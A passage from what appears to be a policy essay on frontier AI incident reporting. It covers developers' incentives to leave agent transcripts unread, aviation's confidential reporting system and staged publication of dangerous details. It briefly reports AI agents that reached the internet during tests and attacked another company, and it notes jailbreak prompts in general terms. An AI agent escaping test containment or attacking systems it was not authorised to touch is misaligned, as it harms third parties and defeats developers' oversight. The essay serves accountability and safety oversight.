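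If the developer does not review the transcripts, its expected cost is half of $25 million, or $12.5 million. If it does review them, the $80 million penalty for concealment would lead it to disclose anything it found, so its expected cost would be $2 million for the review plus half of $40 million, or $22 million. The penalty does not apply to a developer that never looked, because it has found nothing to conceal. Leaving the transcripts unread therefore saves the developer an expected $9.5 million.

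The other two changes work better here. With the safe harbour, a review would cost $12 million, slightly less than the $12.5 million expected cost of not looking. If outsiders detected half of all failures, not looking would cost $25 million and a review $22 million. These figures exclude the main benefit of a review, that the company can fix a problem before it gets worse. That benefit alone may justify a review for a developer that expects to run millions of similar tasks.

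Arnold and Llerena would counter this incentive with minimum requirements for risk assessments. They would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that nobody is punished for finding a problem. They add that regular reporting dates, which METR favours, would reduce the temptation to rush an assessment before a release.

At a minimum, the law could require developers to keep agents' logs for a fixed period, scan the logs of every test that might have had internet access, and have people read a random sample. Developers would report how many runs they reviewed, even if they found nothing. The law could treat a company that skipped the review as if it had known what the review would have found.

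Regulators would find it easier to check that a review took place than that it was thorough. A company could meet a quota by reading thousands of dull transcripts quickly. Inspectors could test for this by planting known failures in the logs and counting how many the reviewers caught.

### How aviation protects people who report

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

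The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. *AI incident reporting*, a review of reporting rules, describes the system as confidential and voluntary, with a neutral recipient and limited immunity.

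Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can send NASA a report about anything they think was unsafe. Analysts with aviation experience read each report and may call the reporter for more detail. NASA then removes identifying information and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing. It warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards and puts many of the anonymised reports in a public database. The system receives around 100,000 reports in a typical year.

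FAA rules prohibit the agency from using a report as evidence against the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA had not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years. They must also have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

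Neither protection covers accidents or criminal offences, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA can also still penalise someone whose conduct shows they are not competent to hold a licence. These exclusions answer much of the objection about negligence, because the system protects people who quickly report honest mistakes, but not those who cause a crash or deliberately break rules.

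The system is also only one part of aviation safety. Airlines have a separate duty to report accidents, and government investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on other industries' systems to argue for a mixture of reporting methods for AI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that a 2014 European aviation regulation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with anonymisation and a "just culture", which protects staff from punishment for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations.

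### What would work for a few AI developers

An AI reporting system would benefit from a recipient without enforcement powers, since developers and their staff have the same reason as pilots to distrust a regulator. It would also benefit from analysts who understand the technology, a short deadline, and warnings to the rest of the industry. After the first failure in the contractor Irregular's tests was discovered, a warning might have helped the other three developers find their own failures sooner, much as United's warning could have helped TWA's pilots.

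Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots. A report that 700 agents had attacked another company would identify OpenAI however carefully an analyst edited it. Milder failures, such as an agent wrongly submitting a form, would be easier to disguise. At first, there would also be too few reports to reveal many patterns.

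The aviation reporting system mainly protects individuals, but companies make the biggest decisions about AI disclosure. A pilot can describe a mistake from memory, while an AI engineer may need the company's logs to understand one. Individual reporting could work for engineers who see a warning ignored, if their employers could not fire them for reporting it. Perhaps only five or six people at a large developer will know about a given test, even though the company employs thousands.

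The FAA's separate programme for companies may be a better model. An airline that discovers an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine if it reports the violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it immediately and makes a fix the FAA accepts. Under similar terms, OpenAI would have had a good reason to report in May, when some agents had reached the internet but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. It might well have lost protection for the July breach, because staff had traced an alarm to the same type of test in June and let the testing continue.

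GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, takes a similar approach. According to Hoefer, it recommends finding ways to encourage candid, early reports, which would make disclosure less damaging to those who report. Its proposals for tracing agents and preserving data would make incidents more likely to be discovered.

GovAI also wants independent investigations, which could instead discourage disclosure, because a developer that reports a near-miss might face an investigation it could have avoided by staying silent. Investigators would need to focus on causes and leave blame to others, as air crash investigators do. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists as unsolved questions what mandatory reporting should cover and how to support voluntary reporting of other incidents.

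The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include the largest developers, warns against using one channel for everything. Its May issue brief treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate tools. The Forum's members would benefit from a channel that regulators could not use against them, but the distinction is useful because a developer could share a lesson with competitors in confidence and still owe the regulator a report that investigators could use.

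Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents on October 28. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, interested countries would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Wong cited aviation as an example. He also pointed out that governments and businesses that use AI see failures themselves, so a pilot need not rely entirely on developers to be candid.

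### Dangerous details and staged publication

When security researchers find a software flaw that attackers could exploit, they usually tell the maker in private and publish once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives makers 90 days. Without a deadline, a company could postpone publication indefinitely by never finishing the fix.

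This approach works less well when some of the affected models cannot be fixed. A prompt that makes one model explain how to produce a dangerous virus may work on others, including downloaded copies that no developer can update. The exact prompt and the answer may then have to stay secret permanently. The public can still learn that the safeguards failed, how testers discovered the failure and whether the developer has fixed its own model.

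Companies may also use the danger of disclosure as an excuse to hide trade secrets or embarrassing mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that worries about intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cites the lack of verification under the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. It suggests varying the detail in a report depending on whether it is for the public, researchers who need to reproduce the failure, or a court. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes releasing part of the data publicly, or regularly reporting trends to oversight bodies.

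For a breach like July's, the developer could tell the victim and the maker of the flawed software within hours, and give the authorities a fuller account within days. Within two weeks, it could publicly disclose what happened, how long it lasted and which safeguard failed. It would publish the technical details after the repair, and let vetted researchers examine the transcripts under confidentiality rules.

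The developer should not be the only judge of what is too dangerous to publish. An outside reviewer with access to the full report could check whether each deletion protects the public or just the company. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to this, since METR can publicly question the redactions Anthropic requires. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to be able to warn other companies with the same vulnerability before the full report is safe to publish.

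Staged publication may make disclosure less damaging to a company, but it also gives the company time to choose its words. The first notice will often contain mistakes, as OpenAI's July explanation of its agents' motives did. If a company risked a deception claim every time it corrected an honest error, its lawyers would keep the first notice as vague as possible. A safe harbour could protect prompt, dated corrections while leaving the company liable for statements it knew were false.
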